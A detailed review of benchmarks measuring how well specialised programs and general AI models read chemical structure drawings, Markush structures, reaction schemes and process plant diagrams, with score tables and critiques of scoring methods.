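The tests used different versions of DECIMER and may have treated stereochemistry differently, but neither difference could explain drops this large. MolScribe's accuracy fell by more than half between US patents and MolRecBench-Wild, partly because the hard drawings were chosen deliberately. MolScribe got 71.9% right on the ordinary journal drawings in Tang, Dang and Wang's tests.

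GPT-5 scored about the same on drawings from Japanese patents as on drawings from journals. MolScribe, a specialised program, led GPT-5 by 57 points on the patent drawings, which are the kind it trained on, but by only 21 points on the journal drawings.

Newer general models do better on journal drawings. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 44.0% in Lin and Fan's test, slightly above MolScribe's score here, although the two tests used different selections of drawings. By mid-2026, then, the best general models had roughly caught up with MolScribe on journal drawings, but both still got most of them wrong.

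### Examples of errors on journal drawings

Yang and colleagues show what the best system of each type did with a few drawings. DECIMER, GTR-Mol-VLM (a vision-language model trained to write out a graph), InternVL3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all correctly read a molecule with several numbered R groups and kept the numbers. Mathpix replaced the R groups with one generic symbol and dropped the phosphorus atoms. If R1 and R2 become the same symbol, nobody can tell which list of options belongs to which position.

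Another drawing has solid and hollow wedges, although the molecule is identical to its mirror image and so has no chirality. GTR-Mol-VLM and two general models, InternVL3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled this correctly. DECIMER, a specialised program, added chirality and also replaced the phenyl group with lead.

All three systems shown correctly listed the atoms and bonds of a simple molecule. On a more complex one, GPT-5's answer was furthest from the drawing. In the full-graph examples, GPT-5 and Gemini correctly used variable labels in place of circles that stood for whole groups, but did poorly on the unusual bond types. These examples were hand-picked, so they can't show how often each error occurs.

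### How the instructions affected the scores

General models scored much lower on graphs than on SMILES. This seems to contradict the earlier advice to ask for a list of atoms and bonds, which was based on GPT-5's results with text input. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to the greater detail a graph requires. But the graph scores also include drawings that SMILES can't express, which are likely to be harder, and some correct chemistry was marked wrong, as with Gemini's benzene ring. The results therefore don't settle which format is better for images. Someone with a batch of drawings could try both on a small sample, using a toolkit to standardise the answers before comparing them.

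One of the graph rules requires labels that the drawing doesn't contain. If the bond from an R group ends inside a ring, the model should put a separately numbered R on every ring carbon that still has a hydrogen. For a benzene ring with one other substituent, the expected answer has five R groups where the drawing shows one. If a model reports a single R with an uncertain position, its answer describes the drawing correctly but doesn't match the reference.

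The worked example in the SMILES instructions describes a picture of 2-methoxypyridine-4-carbonitrile, but the answer given as correct, `[MeO]c1nc(C#N)cc(C)c1`, has a methyl group that isn't in the name and has the nitrile group (CN) on a different ring atom. One faulty example probably had little effect on the scores, but it shows how easily people who know the subject can miss an extra methyl.

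The same instructions let a model return an empty result if the whole image is unreadable, but give it no way to mark a single doubtful atom.

The group's own recognition program drafted each reference structure from the drawing, and annotators with a chemistry background corrected it, with at least two rounds of checks. This took 47 annotators 152 person-days in total, or about 15 minutes per drawing assuming eight-hour days. Correcting a draft is faster than starting from nothing, but people can overlook an error that looks right. Several members of the group also developed GTR-Mol-VLM, which had the highest simplified-graph score, 35.22%. Any errors left over from a similar program would favour it slightly, though its lead over MolScribe was less than one percentage point.

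### Markush structures

In July 2026, Andonian and colleagues compared their program, MarkushGlyph, with two general models on Markush drawings. All three received the same image and instruction. The table also includes MarkushGrapher-2, the earlier program from Strohmeyer and colleagues. In each cell, the first percentage uses the older score, which ignores extra labels, and the second uses the stricter test, which rejects them.

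| System | IP5-M (878 drawings) | M2S (103) | USPTO-M (74) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MarkushGlyph | 58.2 / 52.1 | 61.2 / 61.2 | 59.5 / 54.1 |
| MarkushGrapher-2 | 53.7 / 51.1 | 56.0 / 51.5 | 55.0 / 41.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.3 / 21.2 | 40.8 / 40.8 | 20.3 / 14.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5 / 4.0 | 1.9 / 6.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

IP5-M draws on the US, Japanese, Korean, Chinese and European patent offices. In M2S, the picture also includes the printed text that defines the variable groups. The specialised programs clearly lead on all three sets, but they got only about half of the structures right. MarkushGlyph's advantage over MarkushGrapher-2 on IP5-M shrinks from 4.5 points to one under the stricter test. The 55.0% for MarkushGrapher-2 on USPTO-M is its published score. Andonian and colleagues could reproduce only 41.9%, so stricter scoring doesn't explain the difference between the two figures in that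 cell.

GPT-5.6 Sol did much better than GPT-5. It got 40.8% of the M2S structures right, compared with 3% for GPT-5 under the same score in tests by Strohmeyer and colleagues. The two groups of testers each wrote their own instructions, which may account for some of the difference.

Claude's low scores have a partly different cause, the output format. MarkushGlyph writes each label next to its atom, so that `C<r>Rv</r>` means a carbon with the variable group Rv, whereas standard CXSMILES puts the label in the list at the end. When Andonian and colleagues added a short description of the inline format to the instruction, Claude's score on IP5-M rose from around 5% to 25.9%, or about 180 more drawings out of 878. The description contained no information about the drawings, so Claude must already have been able to read these structures and failed because it didn't write them in a usable form.

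The same description slightly lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score, probably because it already wrote standard CXSMILES. With the notation explained, Claude scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, although Claude had seemed far worse at reading these drawings based on their original scores.

MarkushGlyph still led by more than 30 points on the older score. Some of this gap is surely a difference in reading ability, but MarkushGlyph also trained on 250,000 Markush records in exactly this format. A test of a general model on Markush drawings should include a description of the notation and one or two worked examples. Otherwise it may measure knowledge of CXSMILES more than the ability to read a drawing.

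### Valid answers and correct ones

Strohmeyer and colleagues also counted the valid answers, whether or not they were correct. In the next table, the Markush drawings are from M2S and the single molecules are from Japanese patents. All figures are percentages of the drawings. Subtracting the correct percentage from the valid percentage gives the percentage of drawings with a valid but wrong answer.

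| Model | Markush: valid | Correct | Valid but wrong | Single molecule: valid | Correct | Valid but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30 | 3 | 27 | 74 | 19 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 15 | 0 | 15 | 72 | 32 | 40 |
| MarkushGrapher-2 | 95 | 56 | 39 | 92 | 71 | 21 |

On Markush drawings, most of GPT-5's and DeepSeek-OCR's failures were invalid strings, which software can detect. MarkushGrapher-2 was far more accurate, but it also produced more valid strings that were wrong, on 39% of drawings compared with 27% for GPT-5. If a person discarded the invalid strings, 59% of MarkushGrapher-2's remaining answers would be correct, compared with 10% of GPT-5's, but they would still have to check every structure.

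GPT-5 wrote valid strings much more often for single molecules. Strohmeyer and colleagues suggest that the two general models had few Markush images in their training data. That fits the low validity on M2S, but Claude's improvement shows that missing instructions can cause similar failures.

### Where the specialised Markush programs go wrong

MarkushGrapher-2 got the scaffold right in 73.3% of the IP5-M drawings. It did about as well on variable groups (74.8%), open attachment points (73.0%) and groups that can attach at several positions (78.8%). It did much worse on repeat units, getting only 30.7% right. A repeat unit is usually drawn as a pair of thin brackets with a small letter, and misreading it can add or remove ranges of compounds from the claim.

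The program depends heavily on a component that reads the text in the image and passes on the characters with their positions. Without this component, its accuracy on M2S fell from 56% to 4%, and the share of correct scaffolds fell from 80% to 39%. MarkushGlyph scored higher without a separate text reader, so a program doesn't need one if it has learned to read text from the image itself.

General text-recognition software is a poor substitute. Strohmeyer and colleagues found that one such program, PaddleOCR, often mistook bonds for minus or equals signs. If someone runs it on a patent page and gives the output to a language model, the model may receive characters that aren't on the page.

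Both specialised programs sometimes invent parts. In examples from Andonian and colleagues, MarkushGrapher-2 added a second copy of a fragment made up of R1 and a carbon. MarkushGlyph put a methyl group on a ring nitrogen where the drawing has an open attachment point, the place where the fragment joins the rest of a molecule. In an ordinary drawing, a line that ends without a label means a methyl group, so the program may have applied this convention where it didn't hold. The result looks like a complete molecule and no longer shows where the rest should attach.

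Models also make errors in the definitions of the variable groups. On M2S, MarkushGrapher-2 correctly extracted the whole list of what each variable group may be for 22% of the drawings, and got both the structure and the list right for 13%. GPT-5 got 8% of the lists right and never got both right for the same drawing. A patent claim covers the compounds that the structure and the list allow together, so 13% is the relevant figure for someone who wants to know which compounds a patent covers.

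For now, it is also better to sort drawings of single molecules from drawings of families before choosing a program. MarkushGlyph accepts both, but it got only 69.0% of the US patent molecules right, while OCSRGlyph, which is about one-twentieth the size, got 93.8%. Single molecules made up only 5% of MarkushGlyph's training data. Raising that share to 15% greatly improved its accuracy on them and barely affected its results on families, so one program may eventually be enough for both.

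### Newer models and MedChemBench

The strongest evidence that the latest models handle structures well comes from MedChemBench, which OpenAI introduced on 20 November 2026 in *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?*. It has 99 questions based on 117 papers and patents, with 761 different structures. In a typical question, a model gets the state of a drug project at some point and has to work out what the researchers found next. The score has four parts, and correct molecular structure makes up 37% of it.

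Part of MedChemBench involves reconstructing molecules from diagrams, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Leads MedChemBench With 84.5% Score* (2026). A more detailed Japanese article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、創薬化学でAIを試す評価基準「MedChemBench」公表 最新モデルは84.5％* (2026), says that models assemble a molecule from figures and component groups and receive credit for correct connections and stereochemistry. Neither article mentions SMILES strings, so it is unclear whether the questions also gave the structures as text.

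OpenAI ran 11 of its own models, with ten attempts at each question and no tools. These are the shares of available credit for three of them, at the same high reasoning setting:

| Model | Structure part | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.4% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12.4% | 35.0% |

The newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 84.5% on the whole benchmark. The models differed far more on structure than on anything else. All 11 scored between 44% and 53% on ranking or selecting compounds, and between 38% and 47% on numerical predictions. GPT-6 Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by 25 points overall, and judging by the weight of the structure part, about 18 of those points came from getting the molecules right.

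In one question, the models had to attach two components to a central scaffold and keep an 18-atom ring. GPT-6 Astra was correct in all ten attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and built a 15-atom ring, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna split the molecule into two pieces. Sol's error could come from misreading the drawing or from joining the parts incorrectly, and the score doesn't distinguish the two.

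For the same reason, GPT-6 Astra's 95.4% doesn't measure how often it transcribes drawings correctly. The score gives partial credit, and the task requires combining structures as well as reading them. The score can't be compared with MolScribe's 41% on MolRecBench-Wild, where one wrong bond makes the whole answer wrong. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI also acknowledges the models may have seen the source papers in training. A model that has memorized a compound from a paper can draw it correctly without reading the figure.

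Memory is a less convincing explanation for the differences between models, though, and an independent test supports this. Among the nine models that Xu and colleagues tested on drawings, GPT-6 Astra had the right atoms most often and GPT-6 Luna least often. The two tests are good evidence that GPT-6 Astra reads structures far better than the models of 2025. A model's generation number is a poor guide to how well it reads them, since GPT-6 Luna scored well below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on MedChemBench.

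Scores also depend on the reasoning setting. GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score rose from 37.4% with no reasoning to 59.8% at the maximum, so a result obtained at a high setting doesn't carry over to a cheap batch run that uses less reasoning.

No exact-match results for GPT-6 Astra on MolRecBench-Wild or on Markush drawings seem to have appeared yet. Without them, we can't tell whether the best general model has overtaken the specialised programs on single molecules, or how much of the gap on Markush structures it has closed.

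Extracting data from a whole document is also harder than reading one clear structure. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (June 2026) covers 750 research tasks, many with attached figures, PDFs, tables or chemical files. GPT-Rosalind, the best model in that test, passed 45.1% of the text-only tasks but 28.1% of those with attachments or web links. The two groups contained different tasks, and structure drawings were only a small part of the material, so the gap doesn't measure how well the model reads molecules. But OpenAI's analysis found that models had trouble extracting information from complex figures and using it in the final answer, and a model has to do both when someone uploads a full paper instead of a cropped drawing.

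## Reading reaction schemes

A model can read every molecule in a reaction scheme correctly and still report a reaction that isn't there. A scheme also shows which compound turns into which, under what conditions and with what yield. Invented reactions can be harder to spot than invented atoms, because every compound in an invented reaction may appear in the figure.

### What a scheme adds to its molecules

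*RxnCaption* (2025), which presents a program for reading schemes, describes each reaction by its reactants, conditions and products, each of which can be a drawn structure or text. *Towards Large-scale Chemical Reaction Image Parsing via a Multimodal Large Language Model* (2025) also sorts the condition text into agent, solvent, temperature, time and yield.

Schemes rarely label which chemicals are reagents and which are solvents. MeCN above an arrow stands for acetonitrile, and the reader has to know that it is usually a solvent. The prompt in *ChemVA* (2026) therefore tells the model to use its chemical knowledge to sort such text into reagents and solvents. The model needs that knowledge for the task, but the same knowledge also covers what chemists usually add to this type of reaction, whether or not the scheme shows it.

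Some roles are ambiguous even to chemists. In the preparation of paracetamol, chemists often draw acetic anhydride above the arrow, like a reagent, but it is a reactant because part of it ends up in the product. A scorer that compares reactants and reagents separately may mark a sound reading as wrong.

Compound numbers link the drawing to the rest of the paper. A table or paragraph may mention only "3a", so the reader has to find the structure with that label in the drawing.

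### One scheme, arrow by arrow

Suppose a scheme starts from 4-nitrophenol (compound 1) and branches after the first step:

```
1 --[H2, Pd/C]--> 2 --[acetic anhydride]--> 3
                  |
                  +--[benzoyl chloride]--> 4
```

Compound 2 is 4-aminophenol, 3 is paracetamol and 4 is the matching benzamide. To extract the scheme, a model has to find the compounds at the two ends of each arrow, attach the text beside the arrow, sort that text into roles and write one record per arrow. The correct output has three records: 1 → 2, 2 → 3 and 2 → 4. Here are some ways to invent something without misreading a molecule:

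| Model's record | What the scheme shows | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| 3 → 4, benzoyl chloride | 2 → 4 | following the compound numbers instead of the arrow |
| 1 → 3, acetic anhydride | 1 → 2 → 3 | skipping the intermediate |
| 2 → 4, benzoyl chloride and triethylamine | no triethylamine | chemists usually add a base to this kind of reaction |
| 2 → 3, 85% yield | no yield at this arrow | taking a number from elsewhere in the figure |

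The first record contains one misread arrow, which is two errors if we count reactions, because the record includes a fabricated reaction (3 → 4) and omits a real one (2 → 4). A chemist might notice that paracetamol's acetyl group is missing from compound 4, but software that only checks whether each structure is valid would accept the record.

Models do make the first kind of error. *ReactBench* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) shows a scheme whose arrows run from compound 5 to 4 to 3. When asked for the next compound, models followed the compound numbers instead of the arrows. In another example, GPT-4o reported six end products in a branching scheme that had three.

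Models also split one arrow into several steps when the text beside it is numbered 1), 2), 3). Xu, Bai and colleagues count this as an error because the text describes a single overall transformation. Whether it is one depends on the convention, since the numbers often mark successive laboratory operations. A record can keep them as stages of one reaction, as *RxnExBench* does. If a model writes three separate reactions instead, it has to supply two intermediates that the scheme doesn't show.

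### Tables that fill in variable groups

Many figures draw one general reaction and list the actual experiments below it. A condition table varies the reagents, solvent or temperature to find what works best, and a substrate scope keeps the conditions fixed and varies the molecules. An annotated example in *RxnExBench* converts benzyl phenyl sulfide into benzaldehyde under purple light. The standard conditions are two equivalents of a reagent called A1 in acetonitrile at room temperature, and the table lists departures from them:

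| Entry | Change | Yield (%) | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 70 | 1 |
| 2 | A1, 1 equivalent | 65 | 1 |
| 3 | A2, 2 equivalents | 74 | 1 |
| 4 | A3 to A6 | 16–66 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 °C (or 40 °C) | 54 (or 68) | 2 |
| 6 | acetonitrile at 0.05 | 66 | 1 |
| 7 | acetonitrile at 0.03 | 44 | 1 |
| 8 | no light at 45 °C (or no A1) | no reaction | 2 |

For entry 2, the model takes the sulfide and the aldehyde from the drawing, changes the amount of A1 to one equivalent and keeps the other standard conditions. The variable groups listed in a legend identify A1 as 1,4-dinitrobenzene.

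The eight rows describe 13 experiments. Entry 8 covers two of them, one in the dark and one without A1, so a single record with neither light nor A1 describes an experiment that isn't in the table. Entry 4 gives only a yield range for four reagents, so any yield a model assigns to A4 alone is invented. A model might also add oxygen, a common oxidant in photochemistry. If it omits "no reaction" from entry 8, the failed experiments appear to have worked.

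Even the reference records A1 inconsistently, as the text "A1" in entry 1 and as a SMILES string in entry 2, so a model that treats both entries alike may fail to match one of them.

A substrate scope often shows only the products, and the reader has to work out each reactant from the general scheme. A reactant can therefore belong in the record even if it isn't drawn. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *RXNMINER* that this has a limit. If the reaction replaces a group X in the starting material, the product no longer shows whether X was iodine or bromine. The model has to find X in the figure, and if it writes bromine because bromides are common, it has invented an atom.

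### Questions about a figure

Two of the four main benchmarks ask questions about schemes instead of requiring the model to write out a full record. *RxnBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, December 2025) contains 1,525 multiple-choice questions about 305 schemes from recent journal articles. OpenAI's o4-mini drafted questions and wrong options, and organic chemists then corrected or rewrote them. The wrong options are designed to be plausible, such as the mirror image of the right molecule.

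Gemini 3 Flash did best of 41 models, averaging 96.2% over the English and Chinese versions of the test. GPT-5 scored 92.6% and GPT-4o 74.5%. Guessing would score 25%. Gemini 3 Flash correctly answered 96.4% of the questions on what each reagent does and 90.3% of those on choosing the right structure. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92.5% and 63.4% on the same two types of question, so its main weakness was reading molecules.

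A second part of the benchmark has 540 questions on 108 whole papers, which 23 models received as page images. Gemini 3 Flash again led, but with only 46.3%, while GPT-5 scored 34.5% and GPT-4o 14.1%. The question format explains part of the drop. Any number of the four options can be right, including none, so a random choice among the 16 possible answers succeeds about 6% of the time. The page images were also coarse for structure drawings, at 144 dots per inch.

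Xu, Bai and colleagues' benchmark focuses on arrows and layout. It has 1,618 questions on more than 1,300 diagrams from articles and patents. It was first released in April 2026 and later updated with newer models. It covers 24 models, and the table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of them.

| Model | Counting steps and compounds | Reading conditions, yields and labels | Following arrows | Classifying the layout |
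|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2 | 85.3 | 86.2 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.2 | 87.0 | 91.0 | 57.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.2 | 88.4 | 83.2 | 51.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.7 | 75.4 | 90.4 | 46.5 |
| GPT-4o | 44.1 | 79.7 | 82.0 | 49.5 |

Models follow a given arrow fairly well but often miscount the steps or compounds. For someone extracting data, counting matters more than classifying the layout, because a wrong count means the output has too many or too few reactions. The scores are somewhat too low because the scorer requires an exact string match. When Xu, Bai and colleagues had another model judge the answers by meaning instead, a small Qwen model's score for following arrows rose from 49.7% to 70.1%.

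With the diagrams removed, two Qwen3-VL models without extended reasoning still gave answers, while the reasoning versions declined to answer because there was no picture. In tests by Asadi and colleagues, by contrast, most models confidently described missing images.

### Full reaction records

A question tells the model where to look and often lists the possible answers, but for a full record the model has to find every reaction and fill in every field. *RxnExBench*, from October 2026, tests this on 176 condition tables and 90 substrate scopes with 3,565 reactions in total. A record counts only if every field being checked is right. The first level checks reactants, products and reagents, the second adds catalyst and solvent, and the third requires ten fields, including time and temperature. These are the F1 scores for four of the nine models, together with three chemists who did the same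 task on a sample:

| | First level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemists | 91.3 | 85.3 | 81.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.2 | 9.2 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.5 | 9.6 | 8.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The chemists' scores show that ambiguous figures and inconsistent references explain only a small part of the models' failure. Annotation is slow for people, though, taking almost four hours on average for one condition table and more than five and a half for one substrate scope.

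Wrong molecules were the largest problem, contributing to 75.5% of the errors. When the team supplied the correct SMILES for every drawn molecule alongside the image, GPT-5.5 rose from 23.2% to 42.7% at the first level and Claude Opus 4.6 from 2.5% to 30.0%. So Claude's low score came mostly from getting the structures wrong. But GPT-5.5 still got most records wrong, because it also had to link each row to the general scheme and work out the variable groups.

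Only about 40% of the records GPT-5.5 got right at the first level were still correct at the second, with or without the supplied SMILES. Scores on multiple-choice questions about reagent roles were above 90%, but recognising the right role among four options is easier than filling in every role unprompted. The second level also appears to check amounts and yields, according to the benchmark's appendix, so role errors may not explain the whole drop.

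Hu and colleagues' benchmark, from November 2026, is larger, with 603 figures and 8,547 records. A match requires the reactants and products to be exactly right, including stereochemistry, but reaction conditions don't affect the main score. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, working directly from the image, averaged an F1 of 21.0%, and the best earlier extraction system, ChemEAGLE, reached 25.0%. RxnMiner, which gives the same Qwen model chemistry tools and a fixed procedure, reached 71.0%. An agent without those tools or that procedure reached 59.6%, so most of the gain came from letting the model work in steps.

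For the best-known commercial models, Hu and colleagues report only F1 scores from a judge, Claude Opus 5.5, which saw the figure, the reference and the output:

| Model, directly from the image | F1 | F1 without stereochemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.0 | 81.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.1 | 61.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8 | 56.1 |

For the five models with both kinds of score, the judge gave 3.6 to 6.7 points more than the fixed rules did. The judge might favour a model from the same company, but Claude Opus 5 also led on a measure that did not use the judge, recovering 68.7% of the reference products compared with 51.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With RxnMiner's tools, Claude Opus 5's F1 rose to 86.4%.

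*MACReD* (May 2026) concluded that general models cannot reconstruct structured reaction graphs. Claude Opus 5's result shows that this is no longer true, at least for pairing reactants with products. None of the four benchmarks includes GPT-6 Astra, which read molecules best in the tests described earlier.

Some of the remaining errors spread from one row to many. In one table, Claude Opus 5 left a chlorine atom out of both the starting material and the product, which made all three records wrong. An invented atom in the general scheme would spread the same way. The rows would agree with each other, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the error.

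### How far scores fall from questions to records

The same models appear in several of these tests, so their results can be roughly compared. The first column is the average score across Xu, Bai and colleagues' four question types, and the second is the first-level score in *RxnExBench*.

| Model | Questions about a figure | Full records | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.8 | 0.1 | 64 |
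| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.9 | 19.5 | 54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.6 | 23.2 | 46 |

The figures and scoring differ, so this is only a rough measurement. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score falls by only 38 points if we instead use its records score from Hu and colleagues, which excludes reagents.

Small errors add up in reaction schemes, as they do in single molecules. If a model has an independent 61% chance of getting each of the reactants, products and reagents right, it gets all three right in 0.61³ ≈ 23% of records, which is GPT-5.5's score. Scores that give partial credit are much higher. Hu and colleagues' judge gave GPT-5.6 Sol 93.1% for conditions and 94.6% for yields, although fewer than half of its reactions were fully correct.

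The form of the answer also affects accuracy. In a pilot test for *RxnCaption*, a Gemini model answered 75.9% of questions about schemes correctly but had an F1 of only 35.4% when it had to extract whole reactions and give each molecule's coordinates. GPT-4o's scores were 61.6% and 0.3%. When the team drew numbered boxes around the molecules so the models could refer to them by number, the F1 for whole reactions rose to 81.0% for Gemini and 57.6% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o could evidently tell which molecules reacted to give which, but couldn't give their positions. Numbering the structures on an image before uploading it is an easy way to get part of this benefit.

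### Whether the tests count invented reactions

None of the four benchmarks reports how many reactions or fields the models invented.

| Benchmark | Inventions counted separately from omissions? | Same reactions as text? |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | No. An extra choice and a missing one both make the answer wrong. | No |
| Xu, Bai and colleagues | No. Counting too many steps and too few are both wrong answers. | Yes, for two small models |
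| *RxnExBench* | No. Missing fields have a category, but added ones don't. | No. The SMILES came with the image. |
| Hu and colleagues | The judge lowers a score for unsupported reactions, but the paper gives no totals. | No |

GPT-5.5's precision (23.3%) and recall (23.0%) in *RxnExBench* imply that it returned about 3,500 records, about 820 of them correct, for the 3,565 reactions. It can't have added many whole reactions unless it also missed a similar number. When one table row held several experiments, most models returned far too few, and the best model got the number right only 60% of the time. Missing reactions therefore look more common than extra ones in such tables. Most of the false records are probably real reactions with some details wrong.

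The same reasoning doesn't work for Hu and colleagues' scores, because their precision counts complete reactions while their recall counts products. A record with the right product but a wrong reactant raises recall and lowers precision, so a gap between the two doesn't mean that the model added reactions.

Hu and colleagues' judge checks for added reactions. For a figure with eight real reactions and two unsupported ones, its default formula multiplies the score by 8 / (8 + 2) = 0.8. The judge's replies list each extra reaction, so the team could calculate a fabrication rate from data they already have.

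Counting invented structures also requires a complete reference annotation. Hu and colleagues re-annotated 170 pages from an earlier benchmark and compared 4,675 molecules. The earlier annotation lacked 605 of them, and in 56 cases it specified chirality that the new one did not. If a model had correctly reported one of the 605, the earlier benchmark would have counted it as an invention. Students produced the new annotations, which may also contain mistakes.

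### The same reactions as text

Only Xu, Bai and colleagues replaced the image with text, giving two small models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B, a reference file of each diagram's structures, roles and conditions. The 7B model's score for following arrows fell from 66.5% to 10.8%, and its score for reading conditions, yields and labels fell from 85.8% to 41.1%. They conclude that models need the picture for this kind of reasoning.

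The text may have left out information that the questions asked for. Xu, Bai and colleagues acknowledge that a program's output in much the same format doesn't show which arrow joins which compounds, the order of the steps or where a route branches. The result is a reason to avoid converting a scheme into a list of molecules and conditions, but it doesn't show that models handle reactions worse as text than as images.

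In a second test, they supplied the image and a file that did link reactants to products. GPT-4o's score for counting steps and compounds rose from 44.1% to 57.5%, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's rose from 46.5% to 62.6%. These gains of 13 and 16 points suggest that perception was a substantial part of the problem, although the team blames reasoning instead because both scores stayed below 65%. Once the links are in a file, a short program can count the steps and end products exactly without the model.

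In a fair comparison, current models would answer the same questions from the scheme and from a text version that states every arrow and compound number, for example `2 -> 4: benzoyl chloride`.

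## Reading process plant diagrams

An engineer can find the pressure at which a safety valve opens from the piping and instrumentation diagram (P&ID) or from the DEXPI file behind it. Alimin and Schweidtmann gave language models the same P&ID as an image, as a DEXPI file and in a third form derived from that file. The models did clearly better with text than with the image. This seems to be the only published comparison of its kind, but it covers one drawing, and the researchers didn't count the valves, pumps or pipes that the models invented.

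### One drawing in three forms

In September 2025, Alimin and Schweidtmann put 19 questions to eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic, twice each, about the DEXPI reference P&ID, a drawing with a tank (T4750), two pumps (P4711 and P4712) and two heat exchangers (H1007 and H1008). The models worked from the image, from the raw DEXPI file, or from a graph that the team's system, ChatP&ID, had built from the file.

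The graph starts as a full copy of the file's contents. The program pyDEXPI turns each object, such as a pump, a valve or a length of pipe, into a node. Links between nodes record what belongs to what, where material flows and which instrument controls which valve. The nodes also store details such as diameters and pressures.

This first version is hard to follow because, for example, each valve belongs to a pipe segment, which in turn belongs to a piping system. ChatP&ID therefore condenses it in two stages, first the piping and then the equipment and instruments. It merges minor nodes into the ones they belong to and deletes data that has nothing to do with the process. The complete graph takes 66,000 tokens, compared with about 150,000 for the file, and the two condensed versions take 32,000 and 7,000. In simplified form, the line from the tank to pump P4712 becomes:

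```
(T4750: Tank)-[:send_to]->(66KL21: ButterflyValve)-[:send_to]->(75SA21: CheckValve)
-[:send_to]->(PipeReducer)-[:send_to]->(73KH12: BallValve)-[:send_to]->(P4712: Pump)
```

ChatP&ID has four tools for getting information out of the graph:

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| ContextRAG | gives the model the whole graph as text, minus internal identifiers and similar clutter |
| VectorRAG | finds the nodes whose descriptions are closest in meaning to the question |
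| PathRAG | finds a starting node in the same way, then follows connections until the model has enough to answer |
| CypherRAG | has the model write a database query and returns the result |

VectorRAG and PathRAG rely on descriptions that GPT-4o wrote for each node, so a mistake in a description could end up in the answer. With CypherRAG, the database rejects a badly formed query but will run a well-formed one that retrieves the wrong data.

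### Scores and costs

The table shows each model's average score (out of 1) and average cost per question. The graph results are for the most condensed version with ContextRAG.

| Model | Image | DEXPI file | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.76 ($0.010) | 0.89 ($0.175) | 0.94 ($0.027) |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.83 ($0.002) | 0.88 ($0.034) | 0.91 ($0.004) |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 ($0.002) | 0.73 ($0.286) | 0.83 ($0.027) |
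| GPT-4o-mini | 0.55 ($0.0002) | 0.71 ($0.017) | 0.78 ($0.001) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.66 ($0.038) | 0.78 ($2.077) | 0.85 ($0.162) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 ($0.009) | 0.81 ($0.465) | 0.87 ($0.033) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.62 ($0.007) | 0.81 ($0.464) | 0.88 ($0.032) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.59 ($0.002) | 0.76 ($0.123) | 0.82 ($0.008) |

All eight models did best with the graph and worst with the image. The image was the cheapest input, but GPT-5 took 110 seconds per question with it, compared with 74 with the file and 41 with the graph.

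Most of the graph's advantage over the file came from omitting information. Replacing the file with the complete graph raised scores by at most 5 points and made no difference for three of the models. Condensing the graph added another 2 to 9 points.

The choice of tool mattered too. With the other three tools, GPT-5 scored 0.79 or 0.80, not much better than with the image. The test allowed each tool to run only once per question, which probably lowered these scores. But if a plant has hundreds of drawings, they won't fit into one prompt, so its engineers would need tools like these and couldn't count on a score of 0.94.

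The next table breaks the scores down by type of question for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

| Task (number of questions) | GPT-5: image | File | Graph | Opus 4.1: image | File | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one value (8) | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| List all valves or fittings (2) | 0.61 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Trace a path (5) | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
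| Apply engineering knowledge (3) | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Describe the process (1) | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

When given the image, GPT-5 did worst at listing parts and tracing paths, the tasks closest to extracting information from a plant diagram. It did well at describing the process and answering questions that draw on general engineering knowledge. A fluent, sensible description of a plant is therefore weak evidence that a model has read the drawing correctly.

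### How the grading affects the scores

Another language model graded the answers by comparing each one with a reference answer and scoring it from 1 to 5 on relatedness, completeness, correctness and coherence. Alimin and Schweidtmann call the average of these four scores "accuracy", so a wrong answer still earns credit if it is on topic and clearly written.

In their worked example, safety valve SV 104.01 opens at 6.0 bar, but Claude 3.5 Haiku read a different pressure from the image. The grader gave it 0.2 for correctness and 0.6 for relatedness. These values suggest that the study divided each mark by five, which means that even a useless answer gets 0.2. If Haiku also got 0.6 for completeness and coherence, its overall score was

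(0.2 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.5.

If every wrong answer to a look-up question scored 0.5 and every right one scored 1, GPT-5's 0.79 with the image would mean that it got 58% of these questions right, and its 0.91 with the graph would mean 82%. The gap would be 24 points, twice the published one, so the grading probably overstates how well the image worked.

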